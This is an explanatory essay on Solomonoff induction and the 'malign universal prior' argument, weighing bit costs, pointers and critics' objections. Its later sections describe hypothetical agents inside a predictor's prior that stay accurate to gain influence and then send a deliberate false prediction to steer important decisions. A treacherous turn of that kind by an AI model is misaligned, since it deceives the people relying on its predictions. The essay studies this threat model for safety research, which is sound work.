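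The result doesn't support judging hypotheses by description length, because a line whose slope takes a million digits to write down still belongs to the simple class. The learner is also guaranteed only to find nearly the best line in the class, and that line may be poor. The learner therefore has to use knowledge about fish to limit how far it simplifies. Sterkenburg reports a consensus among philosophers that statistical lessons of this sort are limited and don't explain, for example, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy.

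### Worlds that no program computes

The assumption of an effective source excludes some possible worlds from the start. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai imagines an alien who claims to have a device that decides whether any statement in some rich formal logic is true. Alfred Tarski proved that such a logic can't define its own truth, so the device has no finite description in it. Even a version of Solomonoff induction built on that logic would give the alien's claim a probability of zero, however many correct answers the device produced, while a person would give it a small positive probability. One commenter objected that asking the device about its own answers would lead to a paradox. Dai replied that the device answers questions about statements of the logic, not about the universe that contains the device.

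Dai also distinguishes short descriptions from short programs. For any prior, the phrase "the first string to which this prior gives a probability below 10^(−1000)" is short, but the string it describes has a negligible probability by definition. If simple things ought to be probable, this looks like a mistake. Another commenter answered that the phrase doesn't count as a description, because nobody can use it to compute the string. That answer counts a string as simple only if a short procedure computes it, which is narrower than the ordinary idea of a simple description.

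Uncomputable things can have properties that people can discover, as the Solomonoff prior itself does. This counts against the reply that finite minds couldn't predict an uncomputable world anyway. A more modest reply is to use the prior only for the share of one's belief that goes to computable worlds, but the rest then needs some other basis. Sterkenburg sees little reason to turn effectiveness, which concerns what people can calculate, into a constraint on nature.

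Another problem is that the prior applies to a string of bits arriving through a fixed channel, while people see fire engines and smell milk. Someone has to decide how to encode these experiences as bits. A program can also output the right bits without describing the right world. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells with very simple rules that can carry out any computation. A program could run it until patterns in the grid simulate our physics, and then print what an observer there would see. This program would make the same predictions as one that computed our physics directly. The accuracy guarantee covers only the predictions, so if the Game of Life program were shorter, this wouldn't show that the world is made of cells.

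### Other grounds for judging a hypothesis

Simplicity is only one of the qualities people look for in a theory. Votsis, in *Philosophy of Science and Information*, lists it alongside unification and "non-ad hoc-ness", the absence of patches added only to save a theory from failure. In Bayes' rule, a quality that affects how probable a hypothesis makes the observations belongs in the likelihood, while one that concerns only the hypothesis itself can go into the prior.

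*Running time* is a property of the program, so it can go into the prior, and several formulas put it there. It is less clear whether it should go there. Someone who thinks slow worlds are less likely to exist, perhaps because something has to compute them, has a reason to give them a lower prior. Merely lacking the computing power to run a program is a reason not to use it, but that reason belongs in neither the prior nor the likelihood.

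The likelihood largely accounts for *scope*. Suppose one theory correctly predicts 100 yes-or-no observations, while a rival treats each as a coin toss. The observations then favour the first theory by 2^100 to 1. The prior can account for *unification* through length. A commenter on Dai's post suggests requiring one program to output all the known theories together, so that theories with shared parts need fewer bits. If a theory of falling bodies and a theory of orbits take 400 bits each but share a law of 300 bits, the joint program needs about 500 bits instead of 800. Each patch, by contrast, adds bits. But this only works if the comparison includes everything the theories are meant to cover, because a unified theory may look needlessly long if it is judged on falling bodies alone.

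Description length can favour a hypothesis with the wrong *explanatory structure*. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. A program in which the falling needle causes the storm could predict the same record of needles and storms as a program with the correct cause. If someone pushed the needle down by hand, only the incorrect program would predict a storm, so records of such experiments would distinguish the two through the likelihood. Without such experiments, only the prior can favour one, and the incorrect program may be shorter. If two explanations agree about every bit the predictor will ever receive, the choice between them doesn't affect its predictions, though it still matters to someone who wants to understand the weather.

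*Fit with background knowledge* is captured by how probable a hypothesis makes earlier data. "Smallpox" is a shorter explanation for a rash than "a reaction to the new washing powder", but doctors know that smallpox no longer circulates. The full Solomonoff prior would take this into account if its data included the medical records. Someone who judges explanations of the rash by length alone ignores those records. Background knowledge can also influence the choice of machine. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff long hoped to find an objective machine, but later came to regard the choice as an unavoidable way of putting prior information into the theory.

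*Room for the reasoner* fits in neither place. The full Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no computable world can contain a predictor that uses it. A hypothesis that included the predictor would therefore be missing from the list of programs, and reweighting the programs on the list can't add it.

### A short, slow program against a longer, fast one

Suppose an instrument has produced 10,000 bits, and two programs, Slow and Fast, reproduce all of them. Slow is 300 bits long. It simulates a small universe from its first moment, reads the data from one place in it, and takes 10^30 steps per bit. Fast is 340 bits long, models only the instrument's surroundings, and takes a million steps per bit. Slow prints 0 as the next bit, and Fast prints 1. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows of the table add further assumptions.

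| Criterion | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data so far | neither | Both match every bit. |
| Length | Slow | It is 40 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 10^12 to 1. |
| Running time | Fast | At 10^18 steps a second, Slow needs about 32,000 years for each bit and Fast a trillionth of a second. |
| Scope, if a second instrument stands elsewhere | Slow | It needs 30 more bits to find the new place; Fast needs 200 for a new local model. |
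| Background knowledge, if earlier data have established the local law in Fast | Fast | Fast then needs only 60 further bits; Slow can't reuse the law and needs all 300. |

Judged by length alone, the next bit is almost certainly a 0. Levin's variant, which adds the logarithm of the running time, would penalise Slow by about 80 bits more than Fast. Fast would then lead by about 40 bits, nearly reversing the odds. Treated as a heuristic, length gives a reason to take Slow seriously, but Slow's 40-bit lead on length is small enough that a different universal machine could overturn it, and knowledge about the local law could easily outweigh it.

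The right choice also depends on how the two programs are related. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but the software that uses it to predict the positions of the planets is much longer, partly because it contains numerical shortcuts that save time. When scientists compare Newton's theory with a rival, they count the theory's claims about the world, including the masses and starting positions it needs, but not the shortcuts. If Fast is only a shortcut for working out what Slow implies, the two aren't rivals. A scientist would believe Slow, calculate with Fast, and treat their disagreement about the next bit as an error in the shortcut. If Fast describes a different mechanism, it is a rival, and all the criteria in the table are relevant. Under the Solomonoff prior, every program is a separate hypothesis, even if it is only a shortcut for working out what another program implies.

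An exact calculation from quantum mechanics for a large molecule would take longer than anyone can wait, but chemists don't regard this as evidence against quantum mechanics. This supports leaving running time out of a prior that is meant to express belief. The drawback is that a short program that computes an entire universe then keeps its full weight, as long as it needs few bits to specify where in that universe the data are.

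## The cost of picking out one observer's data in a simulated world

Suppose a program simulates our universe exactly, from its first moment, and the predictor's data come from a video camera in an office. To predict the next frame, the program must also pick out the camera's bits from everything else in the simulation. It therefore needs a *pointer* (some writers call this a bridge rule), which specifies where in the simulated world the data are and how to read them. The bits in the pointer add to the program's length, just as the bits in its physics do.

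The length of such a program is roughly

K(laws) + K(start given laws) + K(pointer given both).

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the laws by which the world changes. The second is the number needed to specify the starting conditions given the laws, and the third is the number needed to specify the pointer given both. A small constant covers the code that joins the parts.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, treats a theory of the universe as a pair of programs. The first generates the whole history of the universe as a string of bits. The second reads that string and outputs what one observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce every observation so far, Hutter recommends the one with the smallest combined length.

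An example from astronomy shows why the second program matters. An Earth-centred model fits astronomers' tables almost directly, because astronomers watch the sky from the Earth. A Sun-centred model gives the planets simpler paths, but its pointer has to convert every position into a direction as seen from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables of 1600 perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better on Hutter's measure only if its simpler paths saved more bits than the conversion added.

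The shortest program for some data may not divide neatly into three parts. For example, it might use the same bits as both a law and a coordinate. The sum of the three parts' lengths is still an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, apart from the small constant.

### What the pointer has to specify

To pick out one observer's data, the program has to specify where the observer is. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if the program lists them in order of age, it can pick out the Sun with a number of about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and one person among seven billion takes another 33. Hutter considers this added length tiny compared with the gain in predictive power from theories of a large universe.

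Those 111 bits don't include the code that makes the lists. A simulation of particles or fields has no ready-made list of stars, so the program also needs a test for what counts as a star and when it formed, and further tests for planets and people. Coordinates would avoid these tests. Specifying one cubic millimetre of the observable universe and one millisecond of the time since the Big Bang takes about 370 bits. But the Earth travels about 30 metres around the Sun in a millisecond, so the program would also need a way to follow the camera instead of reading from the same point.

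The pointer also has to specify the time of the first bit. A round number of time steps has a short description, but the camera probably didn't start recording at a round number. The pointer could instead start at the first appearance of a particular pattern, if that pattern also has a short description.

The pointer must also specify which physical events in the camera count as data. The sensor has millions of light-sensitive cells, and the simulation represents each one as a huge number of particles. The pointer could measure the electric charge in each cell and convert it into a number. It could instead read the finished file from the camera's memory, after the camera has done the conversion, but then it would have to describe how the memory stores a bit.

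Finally, the pointer must specify the correct encoding, including the order of the pixels and colours. A pointer that finds the correct memory cells but swaps 0 and 1 gets every bit wrong, so the first observation rules it out.

### A program that contains every world

The pointer can even hold nearly all the information in a hypothesis. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a very short program that runs all other programs. It alternates between them, because if it ran them one after another, the first program that never halted would block the rest. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. The tenth program gets only one step in 1,024, but every step of every computable world eventually runs.

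Schmidhuber sums up the result as "All universes are cheaper than just one". A program that runs every universe only has to list all programs and divide the time between them. A program for one history usually has to be far longer, because most histories have no short description. If our physics involves true chance, a program for our history alone has to contain the outcome of every chance event, while the program that runs everything computes all the outcomes.

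If our universe is computable, a program that runs every program computes every frame a camera will ever record. But it also computes every other possible continuation of the video, so it predicts nothing. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) notes that we then need a way to distinguish our universe from all the others. One way is to add an index, which gives the number of our universe's program in the list of all programs. There are about 2^n programs of n bits, so the index for an n-bit program needs about n bits, as many as the program itself. Hutter concludes that the program that runs everything, plus an index, is always slightly longer than the indexed program alone.

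Hutter also describes an even simpler program, which writes the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Every finite string appears somewhere in this output, including a complete film of our universe. But to find a film of a billion bits, the pointer has to specify the number whose digits spell out the film. That number also has a billion bits, so the pointer contains all the data and the program compresses nothing. An index into the list of programs can be much shorter than the data because it is itself a program.

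The same reasoning applies to chance events. Suppose the camera's data depend on 1,000 quantum events, each with two equally likely outcomes. A program can compute all 2^1,000 branches without specifying any of the outcomes, but its pointer then needs 1,000 bits to select the right branch. A hypothesis that outputs probabilities doesn't have to select a branch, but it incurs 1 bit of log loss on each event, which adds up to the same 1,000 bits.

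A related proposal, UDASSA, gives an observer more weight if a shorter program can locate that observer's experiences. *Summary of UDASSA* defines it as the universal distribution plus the "absolute self selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, but Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, called it a flawed "stepping stone" to a more general theory of rationality.

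### Four ways to predict a typist

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu's example of predicting what a person types next shows how programs can use fewer bits in one part but need more in another. The bit counts in this table are invented.

| What the program simulates | Laws | Start | Pointer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The typist and the room | 400 | 10,000,000 | 600 | 10,001,000 |
| The Earth | 400 | 50,000 | 2,600 | 53,000 |
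| The universe from its beginning | 400 | 100 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours | 100 | 50 | 3,850 | 4,000 |

The room program has the shortest pointer, because the simulation contains little besides the typist and the keyboard. But it has to start with an adult who already has memories and typing habits, and describe that person's brain in enough detail to predict the next key.

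The Earth program can start long before the typist's birth, from a state that is easier to describe, and let the simulation produce people. This saves bits in describing the starting state but requires a longer pointer, because the pointer must single out one keyboard on the planet.

The universe program also has to locate the Earth, which makes its pointer longer. But its start is very short. Xu thinks the initial conditions of the universe are probably simpler than those of the Earth or any part of it. The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize the program's enormous running time. Xu thinks this program could be shorter than the room and Earth programs, but warns that "pick out the typing" is likely to be a very complicated instruction.

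The last program saves bits if the other universe has simpler laws and a simpler initial state than ours. Its pointer has to find where the data appear in the other universe, which takes 250 bits in the table, and pick out this typist from everything the inhabitants might simulate, which takes 3,600 bits.

Nobody has written any of these programs, so the order in the table is a guess. The order of the first three depends on whether the complexity of a person comes from simple beginnings. If the typist's habits depend on a long series of chance events, the universe program also needs bits for those events, either in its pointer or as log loss.

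### Why an expensive pointer leaves room for a rival

The universe program here is the *intended hypothesis*, the program that models the real world and reads off the data the predictor sees. In the table, the pointer takes up 4,500 of the program's 5,000 bits, or 90 percent. This roughly matches the view of Paul Christiano, who put forward the malign prior argument that Xu's essay presents. He thinks a few bits are enough to specify a rich and lawful world, but that picking out one camera takes many more because its data have no special place in the physics.

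Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. If the laws in the table took 16,000 bits, the pointer would make up only about 22 percent of the intended hypothesis. Hutter calls his figures a rule-of-thumb guess, and nobody has a reliable estimate for the pointer either, so the claim that the pointer accounts for nearly all the length remains uncertain.

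The argument needs only the weaker claim that the intended hypothesis is long enough for a rival to be shorter. If the intended pointer took 20 bits, a rival could save at most 20 bits on its own pointer, and extra complexity elsewhere might cancel the saving. If the intended pointer took 4,500 bits, a rival could save far more. A rival could also save bits if our laws of physics take many bits to specify, because a program that computes a simpler universe doesn't have to contain them.

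A rival's pointer could be shorter because nobody put the office camera in a place that is easy to specify. In the Game of Life, by contrast, a program could read one cell at regular intervals, using a pointer that needs very few bits. If the inhabitants of a simulated world worked out which places a short pointer could specify, they could copy the camera's data there, perhaps to manipulate whoever relies on the predictions.

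In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy traces the rivals' advantage to this saving. She argues that the advantage arises for any *cartesian* predictor, one whose hypotheses are about its own stream of observations. A robust defence, she argues, would probably have to get rid of such hypotheses. A cartesian predictor always needs a pointer, because a description of the world doesn't specify which events the predictor will observe.

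The 3,600 bits for picking out this typist are the weakest part of the illustration. The inhabitants could copy countless other data streams, so the program must specify a place where they copied this one, or a version of their world where they chose to. Each halving of the chance that they choose this stream adds one bit to the rival's length. The rest of the rival takes 400 bits, so the rival is shorter than the intended hypothesis only if picking out the stream takes fewer than 4,600 bits.

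Suppose the inhabitants chose streams at random with the same preference for short programs as the Solomonoff prior. Picking out this stream would then take about 5,000 bits, the full length of the intended hypothesis. The rival would be 5,400 bits long, and the extra 400 bits would make the odds against it about 10^120 to 1. For the rival to be more probable, the inhabitants would have to concentrate on a much smaller set of streams that includes this one, such as streams that feed important decisions.

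## How agents inside a short program could steer predictions

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that the inhabitants of some simulated universes would be able to focus on data streams used in important decisions, and would have a reason to do so. *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten later posts on his argument and its variants.

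In Christiano's example, people build a camera for an AI system, feed the camera's bits to a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, and base economically important decisions on its predictions.

### The argument in seven steps

1. Some very short programs compute large, lawful worlds. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could do it, which means a table of instructions a few lines long. The premise is that rich behaviour doesn't need long rules, and the Game of Life makes this plausible.

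2. Agents evolve in some of these worlds and gradually gain control of most of what happens there. This assumes that evolution is a common result of simple laws, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so the program loses no weight however long this takes.

3. Some of the agents discover their world's laws and starting state, and find that both have very short descriptions in certain programming languages. They conclude that a Solomonoff prior that uses one of those languages gives their world a lot of weight, so their behaviour affects its predictions. A further premise is that some of them want influence or resources in other worlds. If only one civilisation in a thousand acted on this, it would add about 10 bits to the cost of the hypothesis.

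4. The agents guess which output channel the program uses. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control that output by moving iron. Agents in the Game of Life might choose a cell that was live at the start, because a short instruction can single it out, and they could use many likely channels at once. This step needs a channel that is both short to describe and under the agents' control, and critics doubt that agents could identify one.

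5. The agents choose what to send. They search other worlds for people who make important decisions with a prior that gives the agents' own world a lot of weight, because "those are the places where we have the most leverage", as Christiano puts it in a passage quoted by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. They pick one of those places at random, favouring the ones that matter most to them, and send the data that the predictor there will observe. The premise is that they can simulate or reason about other worlds well enough, which nostalgebraist doubts because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable.

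6. The agents keep sending accurate data. Each correct bit keeps their program in the running while other programs fail, so its share of the remaining weight grows. The intended hypothesis makes no mistakes either, so this step assumes that the agents' program had enough weight at the start to compete with it.

7. At a critical prediction, the agents send a false bit. The premise is that changing the decision is worth more to them than staying accurate, because the mistake rules their program out. Christiano expects some agents to stay honest forever, but thinks most would have an agenda. In an example that Xu calls contrived, people are deciding which computer program to write and run next, and the agents steer them towards one that recreates the agents in our world.

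Suppose the agents' program has 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis. Both have matched all the data so far, so the ratio has stayed the same. If the camera is about to record a 1 and the agents send a 0, the predictor gives the 0 a probability of about 99.9 percent. Christiano uses the same ratio to show that the agents can have a large influence even if they are unlikely to carry out the plan. If they carried it out with a probability of one half, the ratio would fall to 500 and their share to 99.8 percent. With a probability of one in a hundred, their share would still be about 91 percent.

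The sum that defines the Solomonoff prior includes the outputs of these programs even if no computer ever runs them. But the agents gain nothing unless someone's decisions depend on the true value of that sum or a good estimate of it.

Christiano also gives a general reason to expect the agents' share to grow. The agents try to imitate the true distribution of the data streams that inform such decisions, weighted by how much each stream matters to them. No predictor can have a lower average log loss on these weighted streams than one that uses this distribution. Averaged over the streams, the logarithm of the agents' share should therefore rise, or at least not fall, as data arrive. Their share can still fall on a particular stream, and the argument doesn't establish whether they will overtake the intended hypothesis there. That depends on how many bits it takes to specify the agents.

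### Why the turn doesn't make the program longer

A program that predicts correctly for N bits and then makes a deliberate mistake seems to need all the code of an always-correct program, plus an instruction to switch after bit N. In the 0101 example, program C departed from program A's pattern after six bits and was 3 bits longer than A. If specifying N takes 30 bits, a program with the switch has about a billionth of the weight of the same program without it. By this reasoning, always-correct programs would always outweigh malign ones.

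The objection is right about programs whose code contains the switch, but Xu replies that the agents' program doesn't contain one. Its code specifies laws, a starting state and an output channel, and contains no reference to N or predictors. The agents work out that accuracy will gain them influence, and they decide when to use that influence. Similarly, a chess program can sacrifice its queen on a particular move without that move being listed in its code, because the code contains a method for choosing moves that leads to the sacrifice in some positions.

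Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes the situation with two invented worlds. The predictor is in Predictoria. The inhabitants of Adversaria run many simulations of Predictoria and interfere with them after important decisions. Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both worlds have the same laws. The program for the real Predictoria then consists of those laws, Predictoria's start and a pointer to the predictor. The program for a simulated Predictoria has a length of

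K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start given laws) + K(pointer to the simulation).

This sum has no term for the simulation technology, the wish to interfere or the hidden machines that carry it out, because all of these develop as the laws run forward from Adversaria's starting state.

Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real Predictoria, so that together they vastly outweigh it. For each simulation to have that much weight, a pointer to it must be no longer than a pointer to the real predictor. If specifying which simulation to read takes 40 extra bits, the trillion simulations together have only about as much weight as the real predictor. Wyeth adds that a complete hypothesis has to specify when Adversaria interferes. He assumes that it interferes only at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, so this may take few bits.

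The turn reduces the malign hypotheses' weight even when the code doesn't mention it. A program that uses no random bits always runs the same way, so its agents either will or won't turn at a given prediction. If the programs whose agents turn at that prediction have a hundredth of the total weight of the programs with agents, the malign hypotheses lose about 7 bits. The loss depends on how often agents would choose that prediction, not on how hard it is to describe N.

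The same reasoning applies beyond cameras. Suppose S is the true continuation of some data and S′ is a false one that matches S up to the critical prediction. The shortest agent-free program for S′ is probably longer than the one for S, because it has to describe the exception. But there may be a shorter program for S′ that computes a reasoner who decides to output it. That program has to specify the reasoner, its goals and its way of choosing a target in fewer bits than the agent-free program uses, which is easier when the agent-free program is long. Since the Solomonoff prior includes every program and sets no limit on running time, it would be surprising if no string had such a reasoner.

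This general claim implies only that S′ gets more weight than it would without agents, and S could still be far more probable. Christiano makes the stronger claim that, for strings such as camera recordings, agents in simple worlds might make S′ at least as probable as S. Other agents might want the predictor to expect S, so it isn't obvious which continuation would be more probable. But if programs containing agents have most of the weight, the prediction depends on what those agents want.

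### The targeting advantage

Agents who want to promote S′ have to single out the data that S and S′ share. If this takes as many bits as the whole intended hypothesis, their hypothesis can't beat the intended one. This happened in the typist example, where the rival was 400 bits too long.

Christiano answers that the agents would ignore nearly all streams. They have no reason to imitate data that nobody uses, or data used with a prior that gives their world almost no weight. Probabilities sum to 1, so they can give the remaining streams the probability that the ignored ones would have received. This gain is the *targeting advantage*, which the sources call the anthropic update.

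Suppose a fraction f of the Solomonoff prior's weight belongs to streams the agents care about, and they imitate only those, in the same proportions as before. Each of those streams becomes 1/f times as probable, which saves log₂(1/f) bits. Let a be the number of bits it takes to specify the agents, including their world, the output channel and their decision to try. The odds of the agents' hypotheses against the intended one are then roughly

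2^(−a) / f,

so the agents are ahead if a is smaller than log₂(1/f). In the example with 400 extra bits, f would have to be below 2^(−400). If one stream in a quadrillion were worth influencing, the saving would be only about 50 bits.

Xu offers figures for two parts of f:

| What the agents restrict themselves to | Share that remains | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds whose universal machine favours the agents | one in a million to one in a billion | 20 to 30 |
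| Important decisions | one in a thousand | 10 |
| Both | one in a billion to one in a trillion | 30 to 40 |

These are guesses. Xu says he isn't sure about the first share, and he offers the second as a conservative figure.

The restriction to important decisions helps the agents because the intended hypothesis has to pick out one camera from everything in the universe. Specifying one star takes about 75 bits, by Hutter's count. If only a billion stars ever have a planet where someone uses such a predictor, agents who consider only those stars need only 30 bits to specify one. A program without agents could also do this with 30 bits by testing each star for such a planet, but its code would have to include the test.

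A program could find a stream that is useful to predict without any agents if it had a short definition of what makes the stream important. Christiano doubts that such a definition would take fewer bits than specifying a world with agents. A camera that guides a robot's decisions, for example, is more important than other objects on Earth but no simpler.

The agents can target only favourable machines because description length depends on the language used. Suppose the laws of the agents' world are short to write on machine V and long on machine W. A prior that gives their world much weight probably uses V, so the agents imitate only data used for decisions made with V. They can infer from their own physics that V is the machine to target, so their program doesn't have to contain a description of it.

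One writer objected that this part of the advantage cancels out. He assumed that agents try to influence decisions that affect worlds with short programs. Agents whose world has a short program on V would care about other worlds with short programs on V, and ours might not be one of them. Specifying agents that care about our world would then take as many extra bits as they had saved. He withdrew the objection after an exchange with Christiano, because the best rival hypothesis without agents has the same problem. A program that directly lists the important decisions made with V needs a standard of importance that covers our world, and it also needs a description of V. The hypothesis with agents may need extra bits for the standard, but it needs none to describe V.

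The argument then depends on whether a program for a world with agents is shorter than such a list-making program. The list-making program would imitate the same streams and have the same targeting advantage, but it would contain no agents who could plan to corrupt its predictions later. Christiano thinks it would be much longer, because even a simple interpreter for a language takes far more bits than the simplest rich world written in that language. The opposing intuition is that intelligent life can arise only in a world that supports general computation, so worlds that produce useful computations may be at least as common as those that produce life. Nobody has settled this by writing either kind of program.

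### A world in sixteen bytes

To estimate a, Xu uses the Game of Life, which programmers have competed to write in as little code as possible. He lists programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. He takes the smallest because the agents concentrate on priors whose machines can run their world from a short program. A friend told him that the 6-byte program contains only about 4 bytes of information.

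The program also needs a starting pattern. Ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and in a variant called HighLife a pattern of twelve cells copies itself. Xu guesses that some pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells leads to intelligent life. Each of the 64 cells is either live or dead, so the pattern takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. He allows 2 more bytes for an instruction to read a certain cell at long, regular intervals. The total is 14 bytes, which he rounds up to "maybe 16", with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.

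The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the weakest part of the estimate. Growing and copying are much easier than evolving intelligence, and nobody knows of a small pattern in the Game of Life that does the latter. The 4 bytes for the rules apply only if the predictor's machine happens to make the Game of Life that short. (A machine that doesn't might favour some other world with agents.)

Xu doesn't convert these bytes into bits and compare them with his figures for the targeting advantage. Christiano's guess is more favourable to the agents. He finds it plausible that, among programs that do something interesting, those whose agents try to influence important predictions have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which means a penalty of at most 20 to 30 bits.

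| Estimate of the agents' cost | Bits | After a saving of 30 to 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess | 20 to 30 | level, or ahead by up to 20 bits |
| Xu, low end (10 bytes) | 80 | behind by 40 to 50 bits |
| Xu, central figure (16 bytes) | 128 | behind by 88 to 98 bits |
| Xu, high end (1,000 bytes) | 8,000 | behind by more than 7,900 bits |

So Xu's shares (one in a million to one in a billion, and one in a thousand) aren't enough for his Game of Life agents to win. At his central figure, the odds against them would still be at least 10^26 to 1.

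The comparison leaves out one advantage the agents have. Xu's shares start from worlds and decisions in which someone already uses a version of the Solomonoff prior. A program could read its output from almost anywhere, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and nearly all of those readings are used in no decision. The intended pointer has to distinguish the camera from all these places, while the agents never consider them. If streams used in decisions made with some version of the Solomonoff prior had less than about one part in 10^29 of the prior's weight, the 16-byte agents would be ahead on either of Xu's figures. That could well be true, given how many places a universe contains, but Xu doesn't estimate this share.

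Xu makes a rough estimate for all the conditions together. Anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior for an important decision has data showing that the world contains observers, that they know about the prior, that they use one particular version and that the decision matters. Xu thinks this data amounts to at least a megabyte of raw information, and concludes that any program matching it would be at least a million bytes long. He estimates that specifying a world with agents takes only 10 to 1,000 of these bytes, or at most 0.1 percent. Nearly a million bytes would be left to specify further details that make the inhabitants want to influence this decision.

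If the surviving programs really are that long, the computation needed to simulate a world with agents is no reason to dismiss them. But a megabyte of data doesn't require a megabyte-long program, since even the 5-bit program A produces endless data. Xu admits to some "cart-horse issues" in this part of his reasoning.

Using the leftover bytes also makes a hypothesis less probable, by a factor of 256 per byte. If the intended hypothesis and its rival each took a million bytes, they would be equally probable. If the rival were 20 bytes longer, the odds against it would be about 10^48 to 1. Their relative probability depends only on the difference between their total lengths, which we can't learn by comparing the length of the agents' world with the size of the data.

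Xu regards the argument as closer to an existence claim than a claim about all worlds. Most civilisations might be too complex or have no interest in the Solomonoff prior, but the argument needs only one that is interested in our decisions and whose program is shorter than the others that predict equally well. Christiano thinks that agents probably make up the largest part of the prior, "perhaps by far", whenever someone uses it for an important decision. Conversations at a conference persuaded Wyeth to take the argument more seriously, and he sees no obvious logical flaw in it. But even if all its premises hold, he doesn't expect Adversaria to start with far more weight than the alternatives. Adversaria saves most of the bits needed to specify an inhabited planet but needs bits to specify its own laws, and he can't tell which amount is larger.

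## Whether such agents could find the output channel and compute what to send

To steer a prediction, agents inside a short program must control the events that the program reads as output and work out what a predictor in another world is about to observe. Critics of Christiano's argument doubt that such agents could do either.

### A tape that nobody inside can read

Michael Cohen, who debated the argument with Christiano at length, uses a Turing machine with several tapes to explain the trouble with the output channel. The machine reads from an input tape, calculates on work tapes, and writes its predictions on an output tape that it can never read back. A simulated world and everyone in it exist as patterns on the work tapes. Since nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, the inhabitants cannot learn by experiment what the machine has written, or whether it has written anything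 yet.

Knowing the laws of their simulated world doesn't help the agents work out how output is written, because the output rule is separate from the rules that run the world. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine runs the same world and writes a 0. The machine in Cohen's example has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. It reads a 0 or a 1 from each of the three tapes, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible situations, and in each it can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Because intelligence doesn't help in guessing among equally probable options, Cohen expects even the cleverest civilisation to do no better than one that picks at random.

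Christiano had suggested that agents would try places with short descriptions, such as a cell that was live at the start, but Cohen thinks those are the wrong places. Agents who want influence have to assume that their program has a lot of weight, since otherwise nothing they do will matter. But if the output came from a simple spot, a much simpler program could probably print the same bits, and that program would have most of the weight. The output is therefore more likely to depend on the most complicated things in the agents' world. Changing those would take a lot of resources, and the rest of the population would probably object.

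Cohen also argues that the agents' safest policy would be to change nothing. If they believe that someone runs their program only while its output matches a real data stream, they can infer from their continued existence that the output has matched so far, and that a deliberate error would end their world.

Christiano replied that nobody has to run these programs, because the decision-makers may only be reasoning about what the prior would predict. An error would then lower the program's weight but kill no one. However, the agents would need some reason to think that their choices affect people who merely reason about them, and Christiano expects many readers to disagree with him mainly on that point. He suggests that the decision-makers might simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether those civilisations commit to such plans. A civilisation that might be in one of those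 simulations would have an ordinary reason to commit.

### Why the agents may not need to know the channel

Christiano accepts that the agents can't discover the output rule, but replies that the intended hypothesis has the same problem. None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example would print the recording from one office camera. To do that, a machine needs many extra states that serve as the long pointer, and most ways of adding states produce garbage. Christiano therefore compares the small probability that a random output rule happens to read that camera with the small probability that it happens to read something the agents have arranged.

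The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't affect this comparison, because it halves both probabilities. It also can't reverse the agents' message at the critical moment. Suppose they send each 1 as a photon of one frequency and each 0 as a photon of another. A program that decodes the two frequencies the wrong way round gets every bit wrong, so the first observation rules it out. The remaining programs decode the photons correctly, so they print the critical bit that the agents intended.

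The agents can also serve many channels at once. In Christiano's story they run experiments at energies that never occur in nature, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in patterns, and build vast numbers of cameras. They never get feedback on whether this works. If they serve 1,000 equally probable channels instead of one, they save about 10 bits.

Christiano returns to the Game of Life to show how complicated a rule for reading an ordinary camera would be. The camera's data would be stored as the magnetism of a moving hard drive made of countless cells, and "magnetism" would be a pattern that only the inhabitants find meaningful. Agents could instead copy the data into a single cell over consecutive time steps. They could also copy it to many places or put it near the region that held the starting pattern. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading the camera such that Christiano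 couldn't find a simpler rule for reading something the agents control.

Cohen objected that rational agents don't treat a guess as certain. A gambler choosing between a certain $90 and an even chance of $100 doesn't toss a coin to decide whether the gamble will pay, then act as if the answer were true. But Christiano's agents don't have to believe their guess. They choose the plan that gives them the most expected influence, and picking a channel at random is one of their options, so the plan they choose should do at least as well as a random pick.

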